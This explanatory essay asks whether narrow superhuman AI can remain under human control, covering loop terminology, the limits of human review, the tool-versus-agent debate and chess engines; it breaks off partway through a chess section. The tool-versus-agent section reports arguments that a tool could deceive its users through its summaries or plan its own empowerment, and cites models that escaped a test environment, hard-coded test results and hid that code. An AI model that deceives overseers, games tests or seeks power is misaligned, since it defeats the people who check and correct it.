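# Can specialised AI be superhuman in its domain and still be controlled by the people who use it?

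## What counts as narrow, superhuman and controlled

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems, such as chess engines and programs that predict a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, outperform every human at a single task. In most such cases, people still decide what to do with the output. Some researchers take this as evidence that superhuman capability and human control can go together, and they want developers to build more systems of this kind and fewer that act on their own. Others expect people to gradually lose control as organisations feed outputs directly into automated processes, reviewers stop checking them, and specialists lose the skills needed to check. The two sides often mean different things by "narrow", "superhuman" and "control", so these terms need to be defined first.

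A police officer has a photograph of an unknown man. Face recognition software compares it with ten million other photographs and returns a name. No person could have done that search, and the officer now has to decide whether to make an arrest. On good images, current software misses fewer than 1% of true matches and wrongly matches fewer than one pair of strangers in a million, according to Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*. People do far worse. But at an error rate of one in a million, a search through ten million strangers still produces about ten false matches. The officer can't repeat the search but can compare the two faces, so much depends on how reliable that comparison is.

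### What a system can do, and what it may do by itself

A narrow (or specialised) system can do only the task or small family of tasks it was built for, unless developers rebuild or retrain it. A widely used classification by Morris and colleagues, which *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces, defines narrow by a "clearly scoped task or set of tasks" and superhuman as outperforming 100% of humans. Its examples of superhuman narrow AI are AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, AlphaZero, which plays board games, and the chess engine Stockfish. The line between narrow and general is not always clear. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, records the objection that generality comes in degrees, which a split into narrow and general hides. This objection applies most strongly to code generators, which do one kind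 of work but usually run on general language models.

"Superhuman" means better than the best human experts on a stated measure, such as accuracy, speed or volume. Software that reads a million files overnight may make more mistakes per file than a careful clerk, in which case enough clerks checking its work can improve its answers. The case for checking is much weaker when the system is also more accurate than the clerks, as the arithmetic below shows.

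A narrow, superhuman system may or may not be autonomous. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) treats autonomy (the capacity to act without outside direction or control) and generality as separate dimensions. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) similarly notes that systems can be "autonomous but limited in scope". Automatic emergency braking, for example, does only one thing, but does it too fast for the driver to step in. A chatbot that will discuss any subject but can only print text is general without being autonomous. A person therefore checks a narrow system's output before it takes effect only if someone has arranged for that.

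Tool AI computes an answer, reports it and leaves the action to a person, while an agent carries out the actions it chooses. Computer scientists define "agent" in many ways, some broad enough to include anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them, but what matters for control is who carries out the action. A chess engine that displays a move is a tool. If the same engine is connected to a program that plays the move, the combination is an agent, even though the engine is no stronger or more general.

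A pipeline is a chain of steps in which one system's output starts the next step, with or without a person in between. The EDPS, the European Union's data protection supervisor, describes a notorious example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared the incomes that welfare recipients had reported with their tax records, and a mismatch often triggered a debt notice. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but many passed them on without checking them properly because management's targets rewarded the number of notices, not their accuracy. The failure was in the pipeline and did not involve superhuman ability, since comparing two sets of records requires none.

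### In, on and out of the loop

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each output before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, no person can step in before the effect occurs. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch, because the system can't proceed without the first but carries on without the second. Moving from "the computer acts if you approve" to "the computer acts unless you veto within ten seconds" may therefore look like a small step on a scale of automation, but it reverses what happens when the person does nothing.

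People who are out of the loop when a system acts may still have some influence beforehand. Nobody can overrule an emergency braking system while it is braking, but engineers can set its sensitivity in advance and revise the setting after reviewing how it performed. Baum and Laux count this as a separate, anticipatory kind of control. It changes the system's policy but not the individual decision, so it does little for someone harmed by that decision.

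Nearly all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described a human in the loop as the present default. Many expected to move to a human on the loop as confidence grew, and one spoke of how to "incrementally release the human".

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, would rather drop the loop metaphor. It comes from control engineering, where a circuit runs from sensors to a controller and back to the machinery, and they argue that decision systems mostly contain no such circuit. They worry that a vendor can label a product "human in the loop" and leave buyers to assume it is safe. But such terms are too common to avoid, and they do specify who has to act for an output to take effect, though not whether that person achieves anything.

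### Nominal and effective control

A person has nominal control if they have the formal power to reject an output. To have effective control, they must also be able to tell when an output is wrong, have the time and freedom to reject it, and be able to stop or undo its effects.

Poland's employment offices show the gap between formal authority and actual control. From 2014 to 2019, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers had the authority to override it, but the EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "pseudo-options" for powers that make no real difference, such as a stop button that doesn't work.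 *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns that badly designed oversight can leave people responsible for preventing harm with no means of doing so.

People can also lose control earlier in the process. In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), the technology executive Tony Bader describes a recruiter who approves a shortlist that software has already ranked. The recruiter can reject any name on the list but never considers the candidates the software left off.

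In the International AI Safety Report 2026, "loss of control" means that an AI system is operating beyond anyone's control, perhaps irrecoverably, according to a summary by ASIS, a security professionals' association. Nothing described above fits that definition. Effective control, in the sense used above, is a more modest standard, and Robodebt's staff lost it while using a system that compared records.

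Even in a well-designed arrangement, human control can weaken over time, mainly through automation bias and learned carelessness. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available evidence contradicts it. Sterz and colleagues point out that it is most likely with a reliable system, because people can rationally turn their attention elsewhere. People then become careless after a long run without bad consequences. Users in the study *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) described similar behaviour, saying they checked less when they were in a hurry or when little seemed to be at stake. One began checking again after an AI cited an article that did not exist. Some of this behaviour is reasonable, because if a tool is right 98 times in 100, someone who doesn't check its output is usually no worse off, and so the habit persists.

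Deskilling is the loss of a person's own ability at a task after a machine has taken over much of it. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) summarises the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 finding that automation leaves people with the hardest remaining job, watching for the unexpected, while taking away the practice that would keep them good at it. Bainbridge also saw a problem that practice cannot solve. An organisation installs the system because it does the job better than the operator, then gives the operator what she called "an impossible task", making sure that the system is doing the job well.

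Whether it is really impossible to control a superhuman specialised AI varies a great deal between fields. Five questions show the differences, and they apply both to chess engines and to systems that select military targets.

1. Who carries out the action? If a person does, the output is only advice until somebody moves. If software does, control comes down to what people can block or stop.

2. Is there an independent check, a way to test the output that does not rely on the system that produced it? Bainbridge's trap closes only where there is none. Plenty of answers are hard to find and easy to test, like a finished sudoku. The police officer can ask where the man was on the day of the crime, which is evidence that owes nothing to the software. A reviewer's own judgement may be less independent than it feels: Baum and Laux describe a clinician who has worked with a warning system for so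 long that she has come to see danger the way its model does.

3. How much time does each decision get? Some social media moderators have seconds to judge a post that software has flagged. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends a maximum workload per shift and no other duties alongside the reviewing.

4. Can the person disagree without penalty? The penalty need not be a reprimand. Sterz and colleagues suggest that having to file a report after each override may be enough to put people off.

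5. Can the effect be undone? A bad move in a practice game costs nothing. The police can release a man they wrongly arrested, but they cannot give him back the night in the cells.

### When review adds errors

Even if a person has the time and authority to review the results and is fairly good at spotting mistakes, their review may not make the results more accurate. The following numbers are invented for illustration.

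Suppose a tool produces 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are wrong. A reviewer checks all of them, corrects 60% of the errors and wrongly overturns 3% of the right answers. The review leaves 8 of the original errors and adds about 29 new ones (3% of 980), which raises the total from 20 to about 37.

Let *e* be the tool's error rate, *c* the share of errors that the reviewer catches and corrects, and *w* the share of right answers that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Review removes *c* × *e* errors per output and adds *w* × (1 − *e*). It therefore helps only if

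*c* × *e* > *w* × (1 − *e*), or equivalently *e* > *w* / (*w* + *c*).

With the numbers above, the threshold is 0.03 / 0.63, or about 4.8%. The tool's error rate is 2%, so review does harm. Sharper eyes would not rescue it, either. A reviewer who caught all 20 errors and still overturned 3% of the right answers would finish with 29. With the same reviewer and different tools, the picture looks like this:

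| Tool's errors per 1,000 | Errors after review | Highest overturn rate at which review breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67 | 6.7% |
| 50 | 48.5 | 3.2% |
| 20 | 37.4 | 1.2% |
| 5 | 31.9 | 0.3% |

Researchers who study AI systems that correct other AI systems have found the same rule. In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) calculates that when the first answers are 75% accurate, correction improves accuracy only if the share of wrong answers it fixes is more than three times the share of right answers it spoils. At 95% accuracy, it must be more than nineteen times. In one of his experiments, a language model was shown another model's worked solutions to 500 arithmetic problems. It then corrected 32 of its own wrong answers and changed 114 right ones to wrong ones. *When Self-Verification Hurts* (2026) derives the same threshold for the automatic repair of answers about finance.

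Human reviewers can make decisions less accurate when they overrule a model that is better than they are. In the lie-detection experiment in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people who saw the predictions of a model with 90% accuracy were right 76% of the time. They would have been right 89% of the time if they had always followed the model. People are notoriously poor at detecting lies, but the pattern extends beyond this task. Wilson and colleagues cite a survey by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, which found that combining people with AI lowered performance when the AI was better than the people and raised it when the AI was not.

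The better the tool, the harder it is to justify this kind of review on accuracy alone, because there are fewer errors to catch and more right answers to spoil. *HalluPrism* (2026) shows that once the tool's accuracy passes 50%, a one-point cut in the share of right answers overturned improves accuracy more than a one-point rise in the share of errors caught. For a tool that is right 98% of the time, the improvement is 49 times as large.

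Even the table overstates how well a reviewer would do, since it assumes that a good tool's errors are as easy to spot as a bad tool's. Edakoth and colleagues tested a similar assumption. They showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs of faces, most of them strangers whom commercial software had scored as similar enough to match. The volunteers mistook 8.5% of the pairs that passed only a looser security setting for the same person, compared with 21% of those that passed a stricter one. The stricter setting had removed the errors that were easy to spot, so the strangers who still matched looked more alike.

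The volunteers also accepted only 67% of the true matches. That figure may be low because the researchers had picked the hardest true matches, and because nine of every twelve pairs showed two different people, which may have tilted the volunteers towards answering "different". Taken at face value, the two results give a *c* of 0.79 and a *w* of 0.33, so by the rule, review helps when more than about 29% of the matches are false. A rate that high is quite possible in a small set of borderline matches, though wildly implausible across everything the software produces. This is the reason for the common advice to send people only the doubtful outputs, which works as long as something other than the tool's own confidence can pick them out.

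The rule also treats all errors as equally harmful, which they often are not. If a missed error does ten times the harm of a wrong overturn, the 20 errors in the example count as 200 before review, and the total falls to about 109 after it. The reviewer therefore nearly halves the harm, despite making the results less accurate. With this weighting, the threshold drops from 4.8% to about 0.5%.

Error counts don't capture every reason for human review. In *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, staff who worked with an algorithm decided which reports to investigate. The gaps between groups by race, ethnicity, gender and income were smaller than the algorithm would have produced alone. An organisation may also want people who can take over when the tool breaks down or conditions change, and those people need regular practice. In its checklist, the EDPS proposes regularly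 testing operators without the system's help and inserting deliberate anomalies into their work. Planting errors is also about the only way to find out what *c* is, because the log doesn't show which errors reviewers miss in ordinary work.

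## The case for building tools, and the arguments that they do not stay tools

Advocates of tool AI focus on how a system is designed, before an organisation starts using it and has to work out how much of its output people can review. They want developers to build systems that leave the action to a person.

Holden Karnofsky made an influential early case for building tools in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). He was then co-executive director of GiveWell, which assesses charities. One charity he looked at, the Singularity Institute, hoped to work out how to make a superintelligent machine "Friendly" before anybody built an unfriendly one. Karnofsky objected that it had ignored a safer kind of machine, such as Google Maps. The software scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes that route can change the settings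 and get another.

Karnofsky described tools and agents as two programs with the same first step. Given some data *D*, each calculates the action *A* that would maximise a parameter *P*, such as the speed of a journey. The agent then executes *A*, while the tool summarises the calculation for its user, including the likely effects of *A* and what other actions would score well. He thought programmers could separate the two steps in nearly all modern software. Watson, IBM's quiz-playing computer, spoke its answers on television, for example, but it could as easily have displayed its top candidates with a score for each. Because neither of the tool's steps is an instruction to increase *P* in the world, he saw no reason to expect the summary to deceive anyone.

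Karnofsky thought that even artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that matches people across the whole range of intellectual work, could run as a tool. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, wants developers to stop short of AGI. In *Keep the Future Human*, he argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. Systems with only one of these properties worry him least. His examples, in the chapter *Engineering the future*, are an auction bidding bot (autonomous), a small language model (general) and the Go program AlphaGo (intelligent), which he calls "capable but narrow and very controllable". Systems with two of the properties are more useful and harder to manage. He wants governments to stop developers from combining all three at or above the level of the most capable humans.

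Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also want AI to remain a tool, but they are much less alarmed than Aguirre. *AI as Normal Technology*, their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI's effects to unfold over decades, giving organisations and regulators time to adapt. They disagree with Aguirre about drastic measures against superintelligence, which they think would make matters worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

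In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposes that general ability can come from a growing collection of services, each doing a bounded task such as translating a document or designing a component. Some services might be agents, but no single machine would need to have all the abilities or pursue its own goals across all the tasks.

For narrow systems, the case comes down to this:

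1. Narrow systems can deliver most of what people want from AI.
2. They have no aims outside their task.
3. People carry out the actions.
4. So people stay in control.

Nobody quoted above makes the argument in exactly this form, and Karnofsky and Drexler would apply much of it to far broader systems. The conclusion also requires that the people who carry out an action can tell whether it is good, a premise advocates tend to leave unstated.

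### Whether narrow systems deliver most of the value

Aguirre thinks "we may lose surprisingly little" by giving up AGI. Systems that recognise speech, play games and model scientific data are already superhuman at those tasks and use far less computation than the largest general models. He points out that physics already has physicists, so it needs better instruments for them. He admits that cures for diseases would take longer and calls this "a real cost". But he thinks waiting is the better choice, because people can still build AGI later if they find a safe way, while a disaster might be permanent.

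Nobody has measured what share of AI's possible benefits narrow systems could supply, so "most" is a guess. Waiting also does more harm than Aguirre's comparison suggests, because the people who die in the meantime don't get the cures. Still, superhuman narrow systems such as AlphaFold show that the share isn't trivial.

The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools will be both less intelligent and less profitable than agents. An agent can always choose to only report, so it can match a tool on problems where acting doesn't help and beat it on problems where acting does, provided it has had enough experience to tell them apart. An algorithm that chooses its own examples can also learn more from less data, just as a clinical trial that can stop as soon as the answer is clear often needs only a fraction of the patients that a fixed-size trial would.

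But Branwen counts many things as actions, including choosing which part of an image to spend computation on, deciding how long to train, picking which data to sample, and running experiments in the outside world. Only the experiments remove anything from human control. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, with nobody approving the moves, and the finished program can still be a tool that displays a move and waits. The argument is therefore strong where a system must act on the world to learn about it, as in laboratory research, and weak where it can practise in a simulation.

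Advocates can also try to get the benefits of generality by combining narrow systems. Aguirre suggests composites of AI components and ordinary software that would be general and highly capable as a whole, even though no single component came close to AGI. Drexler's services are a larger version of the same idea. But a composite is a pipeline, so somebody has to decide at each step whether a person reviews one system's output before it goes to the next. The composite is slow if a person reviews every step, but if nobody reviews any of them, the tools together form an agent.

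Drexler tries to avoid the choice between speed and human control by distinguishing three human roles. People who participate in a process may slow it down, but people who set its objectives or monitor its results can work alongside it without delaying it. He makes this argument about basic AI research, whose products don't directly affect the outside world, but he expects many applications to need extensive human involvement.

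Developers have also departed from the picture of one system per task. They now build many specialised products on the same few general language models, so a product with a narrow job may have broad abilities. *"Reframing Superintelligence" + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler's update after those models arrived, keeps the framework and applies it to combinations of AI systems that include them. That may well be the right way to describe such products, but someone who relies on a system being unable to do anything outside its task needs to know which model it runs on.

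### Whether a tool can have aims outside its task

Deceiving a driver would not raise a route's score in Google Maps. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong doubts that the same would hold for a superintelligent tool with a large, open-ended goal. In *Tools versus agents* (2012), he imagines asking one how to prevent human suffering. The plan with the highest score might be to kill everyone. The user might not recognise this, because the plan would consist of steps such as funding a certain laboratory, running a certain algorithm and emailing a certain politician, which nobody could judge without the machine's own summary. If developers reward summaries that people approve of, the highest-scoring summary of a terrible plan may be a false one. Armstrong concludes that "the summary ability is nearly the entirety of the problem".

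In *Tools want to become agents* (2014), Armstrong further argued that a good plan makes the best use of the available resources, including the AI itself. For almost any goal, the best plan may therefore be to turn the tool into an agent that pursues that goal. Even a plan that doesn't say this explicitly could give the tool much the same power by leading people to consult it often and follow its advice.

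These arguments don't apply to AlphaGo, which can only pick a legal move on a board of 361 points and so can't choose to be given more computers. Google Maps can only pick a sequence of roads. Armstrong grants that tools seem very effective for finding routes, and a commenter on his 2014 post observed that Google Maps directs you to the place you asked for. A system's plan can include giving the AI more power only if the system can choose among things that people and institutions might do and predict how they would respond, which makes it a general planner. People needn't trust the motives of a truly narrow system, because they can rely on the short list of things it can output.

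A video recommender is an awkward in-between case. It has a narrow job and a limited set of outputs, but developers may score it by how viewers react. Branwen notes that YouTube went from predicting the next video a user would watch to using reinforcement learning, in which software learns which choices bring the most reward. Such a system can learn to influence its users even if it can't plan anything else. So it matters both whether a system is narrow and whether changing people's behaviour would improve its score.

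Drexler proposes to solve the problem of seductive advice by changing what developers reward. If advice is worth *v* when the client follows it and nothing otherwise, and the client follows it with probability *q*, then a system that developers optimise for results will maximise *q* × *v*. In a hypothetical case, half of clients would accept a sound plan worth 10, and 90% would accept a flashier plan worth 7. The products are 5 and 6.3, so the system recommends the flashier plan. It could raise the score to 9 by hiding the sound plan's drawbacks so that 90% of clients accepted it.

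Drexler would have developers optimise *v* alone, the result if the client follows the advice. The sound plan then wins by 10 to 7. Hiding its drawbacks gains nothing, because *q* no longer counts.

That removes the reward for persuasion, but it doesn't settle Armstrong's other worry, since "put the AI in charge" may be the plan with the highest *v*. Drexler accepts that his method does not rule out options that meet the stated goal in a perverse way. Avoiding such options depends on how good the options are and how well the system assesses them. He also expects competition to favour appealing advice over good advice, as it already does with news.

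Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, object that developers can't make an AI docile just by deciding to. On the book's website, *Aren't AIs just tools?* describes AI systems as "grown, not crafted" and warns that training them to be more effective tends to make them behave more like agents. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which escaped its test environment to fix broken tests. Another is Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in 2025. On some programming tasks, it returned the values needed to pass the tests instead of writing a general solution. Some users reported that it also hid the code that did this.

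Both examples involve general language models doing tasks with many steps. AlphaFold's developers also trained it to be effective, but it still outputs a set of coordinates for atoms. Cheating can still occur in narrow systems, though, because training can teach any system to score well for the wrong reasons. A narrow tool that has learned a bad shortcut gives wrong answers, which people may catch if they have an independent check.

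Karnofsky became more worried about advanced AI as he got to know people in the field better, as he explained in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016). He had assumed that the experts had strong reasons for being unconcerned, and he thought the difference between tools and agents might be one of them. His change of mind was about the risks of advanced AI in general, and it gives no reason to worry about a tool like Google Maps.

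### Whether people go on carrying out the actions

The economic argument is a much more serious problem for narrow systems. Branwen points out that people rarely want advice for its own sake. They ask for directions because they want to arrive, and many would rather not drive. Once software can give good enough advice, companies can make money by letting it act on that advice too.

The incentive gets stronger as the software improves. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, limits how much a whole process can gain from speeding up one part of it. If the human step takes a share *h* of the total time, then making everything else instantaneous speeds up the process by a factor of at most 1/*h*. In Branwen's example, a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system, so faster software can at most double the system's speed.

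Suppose software needs nine minutes to produce an output and a reviewer needs one minute to check it. Removing the reviewer would cut the time by a tenth, which is hardly worth the risk. Engineers then make the software 90 times as fast, so that it needs six seconds. The check now takes up 60 of the 66 seconds, and removing it would make the process eleven times as fast. By the rule for reviewers given earlier, a more accurate tool also leaves fewer errors for the reviewer to catch. So when a tool becomes both faster and more accurate, review takes up a larger share of the time and does less good.

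None of this requires a general planner. Branwen's main example is high-frequency trading, where a firm with too many people in the loop would be too slow to make a profit. Knight Capital, a trading firm that operated this way, lost money when its software went wrong. Branwen argues that in such cases people can find it difficult to identify the fault and step in before the losses mount.

Tools can also become agents without any pressure from competitors. A system administrator who commented on Karnofsky's post said he usually writes a program to answer a question and, once it does so reliably, lets it act with as little human input as possible. He called the progression from question-answerer to tool to agent natural. He said that learning to do this safely had taken him long experience and many errors, and that he still got surprises. Programming assistants have changed in a similar way,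 from completing a line of code to carrying out whole tasks.

People may not control the result even when they carry out every action themselves. Branwen notes that many drivers follow directions from Google Maps and Waze, which changes the traffic that the software predicts. If everyone takes the route that looks quickest for them, they can all end up with a slower journey. A driver who refuses the suggested route still can't prevent the traffic jam alone.

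The defenders concede much of this. Drexler expects AI to take over fast, "tactical" decisions such as guiding missiles and trading shares, because anyone who insists on a human decision will lose to someone who doesn't. He thinks strategic decisions are different because they are seldom urgent, the stakes are higher, and people often disagree about what counts as a good outcome. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so leaders can get most of the benefit and still choose for themselves. They can also approve in advance how a system should respond to a sudden event, as US nuclear planners do.

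This is persuasive for a general choosing between campaigns or a board considering a merger. It is less helpful when an organisation makes thousands of small decisions that together amount to a policy. Australia's Robodebt scheme automatically generated huge numbers of debt notices, none of which was important enough on its own to count as a strategic decision.

Narayanan and Kapoor go further than Drexler. They argue that if a person has to approve every output, most of the benefit of automation disappears, so the person either starts approving outputs without checking them or loses out to a less safe competitor. They therefore favour other kinds of control. Engineers can audit a system before and during use, monitor it for unusual behaviour, give it access only to what it needs, and make its actions reversible. They can also install circuit breakers that stop it automatically at a set limit.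 For the few jobs that need superhuman speed, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, people already build tightly limited automatic tools and keep control of the plant as a whole.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to control AI mainly because of market pressure, since badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. Their evidence is the record of four self-driving car companies. Waymo, which they consider the most careful, became the leader. Cruise took more risks, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Tesla was still facing lawsuits and regulators when they wrote. Four companies is a small sample, and self-driving cars are unusual because everybody can see when they fail. An employer whose software wrongly rejects good applicants may never find out, so the software's maker may lose no business. Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge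 that companies have often skimped on safety when the harm fell on other people, and they want regulation to deal with that. Their analysis excludes military AI.

Both sides expect machines to take many actions without human approval. They disagree about whether people can keep control by setting the limits and watching the results.

### Whether acting amounts to controlling

Even if an organisation resists all this pressure and keeps a person in charge of every action, the conclusion doesn't follow unless that person can tell good outputs from bad ones. Bainbridge's work on industrial automation, mentioned earlier, casts doubt on whether people can. She studied process plants run by automatic controllers, which were narrower than anything in this debate, so nobody can dismiss her argument as speculation about superintelligence.

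She begins with the designer, who sees the operator as unreliable and tries to automate the job. The designer's own mistakes then become a major source of problems. The operator is also left with the tasks that the designer "cannot think how to automate" (quoted in Inner Airmanship's *Isn't It Ironic, Don't You Think*, 2018). These tasks may have little to do with one another, and often nobody has thought about how to support the person who has to do them.

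One task left to human operators is taking over when the automation fails. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) says this takes manual skill to stabilise the process and cognitive skill to diagnose the fault. She cites studies of operators who had to move a plant's output to a new level. Experienced operators did this smoothly and quickly, making as few adjustments as they could, while inexperienced operators made the output swing back and forth around the target.

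Skills like these fade without practice. *AI and the ironies of automation* quotes the observation that a formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring "may now be an inexperienced one", and applies it to people who check the output of language models. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) points out that switching from watching to acting also takes time. When the system fails, operators therefore need their skills most but have had little recent practice, and they often have little time to act.

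The objection applies fully to narrow tools, including tools that never act. Branwen mentions drivers who follow satellite navigation until they can no longer judge its directions. At that point, people may spoil more decisions than they correct. How much skill people lose, and how quickly, depends on the job. Bainbridge's argument is also weaker where the operator can check the tool's output independently.

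Automatic safeguards avoid part of the problem. A circuit breaker that halts trading when prices fall too far doesn't rely on a trader's reflexes. But someone has to choose the limit and work out what went wrong before trading resumes, and both tasks take the kind of understanding that Bainbridge thought people would lose. The safeguard also needs a safe state to fall back on, and an aircraft in flight can't stop for fifteen minutes the way a stock exchange can.

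Narayanan and Kapoor are optimistic partly because they expect few fields to become like chess, where a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine. They predict, for instance, that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are right, people will usually know enough to question their tools' output. But protein-structure prediction is already like chess in this respect, and in any other field that becomes so, control will depend less on the user's judgement and more on outside checks.

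### What the law could hold in place

If competition pushes people out of the loop, governments can regulate the competitors. Branwen admits that regulation, along with the fear of rare disasters, could slow or stop the spread of agents, though he expects the pressure to remain. Aguirre proposes hard caps on the computation used to train and run AI. He would also make developers strictly liable for systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence, so they would have to pay for any harm even if nobody could show they had been careless. More limited systems would get safe harbours from this liability, and regulators would demand more evidence of safety for riskier systems.

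These rules would make general agents expensive compared with tools, which is a real answer to the economic argument. They would do far less to keep people in charge of narrow systems. A fully autonomous trading program, even a superhuman one, would not fall under the strictest rules because it isn't general.

Aguirre has a separate requirement that fits narrow systems better. If a system acts by itself, he wants a guarantee that limits what it can do, stated as a probability of failure with a reason to believe that number. Engineers in other safety-critical fields already publish such figures. The strongest reason would be a mathematical proof, for example that a person can always shut the system down. People can currently prove such things for short programs and simple properties, and Aguirre calls the extension to AI "a very ambitious program". It should be easier for a system with a small,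 fixed set of outputs than for a general one, because engineers can at least list everything it can do. Even with a proof that the shutdown works, people would still have to decide when to use it.

Rules for particular industries can cover systems that a cap on computation would miss. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part. Regulators responded with new curbs, including circuit breakers. Aviation regulators have held AI to existing safety standards. Rules like these limit how much damage a system can do before people can intervene, without requiring a person to approve each action.

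### Control by the wrong person

A tool can stay fully under its user's control and still do great harm, because the user may want it to. Aguirre compares a chainsaw with a pet tiger. The chainsaw has no will of its own, but it is still dangerous. He answers the question of whether people can manage powerful tools with "a clear...maybe".

One risk Aguirre describes is that tools will give many people abilities that used to depend on a particular person or organisation. Somebody who wants a new chemical weapon can already try to hire a team of chemists, but that takes money, and the chemists must agree to do something plainly illegal and dangerous. A capable tool could remove both obstacles. Developers can build in safeguards, but users can usually remove them once a model is released for anyone to modify. Aguirre therefore wants strong restrictions on what developers may release, similar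 to those on details of nuclear technology and explosives. Drexler likewise expects the leading concern to be people who use AI to deceive others on a huge scale for profit or power.

Better user control offers no protection here and may make things worse, because a tool that does exactly what its user wants will not refuse to take part or go to the police, as a chemist could.

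## Chess and Go engines

Chess players have worked with superhuman machines for longer than almost anyone else. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and amateurs can now run far stronger programs at home. These programs have remained tools, but the amount their users contribute has changed.

### How an engine chooses a move

A classical chess engine looks ahead assuming that each side will pick its best move, a method called minimax. Suppose White can play A or B, and higher scores are better for White. After A, Black has two replies, which lead to scores of +0.5 and −0.2. Black would choose the second, so A is worth −0.2. After B, the first reply the engine tries leads to a score of −3. B can't be worth more than that, so the engine rejects it without examining Black's other replies. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, saves a huge amount of work. *How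 Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) lists other standard parts, such as a memory of positions the engine has already analysed and tables that give the exact result of simple endgames. These tables now cover every position with up to seven pieces.

In most other positions, the search has to stop before the game is over, so the engine can only estimate who is winning. Stockfish, the strongest open-source engine of the classical type, now makes this estimate with a neural network. In DeepMind's AlphaZero, the network also guides the search towards promising moves. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, works similarly. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) describes how part of Leela's network gives every legal move in a position a probability.

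The user sees very little of this. *LLM CHESS* (2025) used Stockfish to grade games, searching 20 plies deep (ten moves by each side). For each position, Stockfish returned either a forced checkmate or a score in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). A score of +150 means that White's advantage is worth about a pawn and a half. An engine can also show the sequence of moves it predicts, but it gives no reasons. Its output is limited to legal moves and evaluations, however powerful the computer it runs on.

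### What people added in freestyle chess

Between 2005 and 2008, eight online tournaments let people use any computers they liked during a game. Players call this format freestyle chess, and a person and an engine working together a "centaur". Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won the 2005 event. Kasparov wrote that a weak player with a machine and a better process had proved superior to a strong computer alone, and even to a strong player with a machine and a worse process. The amateurs' process was how they queried the engines and decided what to examine more deeply.

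*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, by the computer scientist Kenneth Regan, covers far more games than that one tournament. It compares 850 freestyle performances with 849 by engines playing alone in the same years, using Stockfish 4, released in 2013, to judge the moves. The freestyle teams did much better on how often they matched Stockfish's choice of move, taking 8 of the top 10 places, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. Regan also measured how much the players' moves worsened their positions, by Stockfish's scoring. Here the teams came out slightly behind the engines, both in the raw figures and after an adjustment for the larger errors that players make when one side is already well ahead.

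Two moves can be equally good, so a player can disagree with Stockfish without making an error. The error measures are therefore a better test of whether people improved the moves, and on those measures they didn't. But the comparison put the teams at a disadvantage because they had less time. The engines' strong results came from a series of matches in which each engine had two hours for its first 40 moves, while freestyle players had 60 to 90 minutes for the whole game, plus 15 to 30 seconds a move. People may well have improved the play, but perhaps by no more than the engine would have improved by itself with more time.

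Regan's earlier version of the study had a more basic problem because it used the engine Rybka 3 to evaluate moves. Many of the teams had played with earlier versions of Rybka, so their moves might have scored well only because the engines were similar. He switched to Stockfish to avoid this. Anyone who wants to check a superhuman player faces the same difficulty, because only another engine is strong enough to evaluate its moves, and the two may make the same mistakes.

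According to Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024), the human partner usually chose which engine to follow when the engines disagreed, and seldom added chess judgement. Software can now make that choice too. DeepMind researchers combined up to ten systems with different strategies, starting with AlphaZero, so that the program could turn to another when one got stuck. The combination played better than AlphaZero alone.

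### What Edwards saw that his engines did not

Correspondence players have days for each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets them use engines, so this should be where people can improve on a machine's chess, if they still can anywhere. In *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (2023), Jon Edwards describes how he won the 32nd world title with two servers that could examine nearly 100 million positions a second. He spent a good deal of money on the servers but still chose every move himself.

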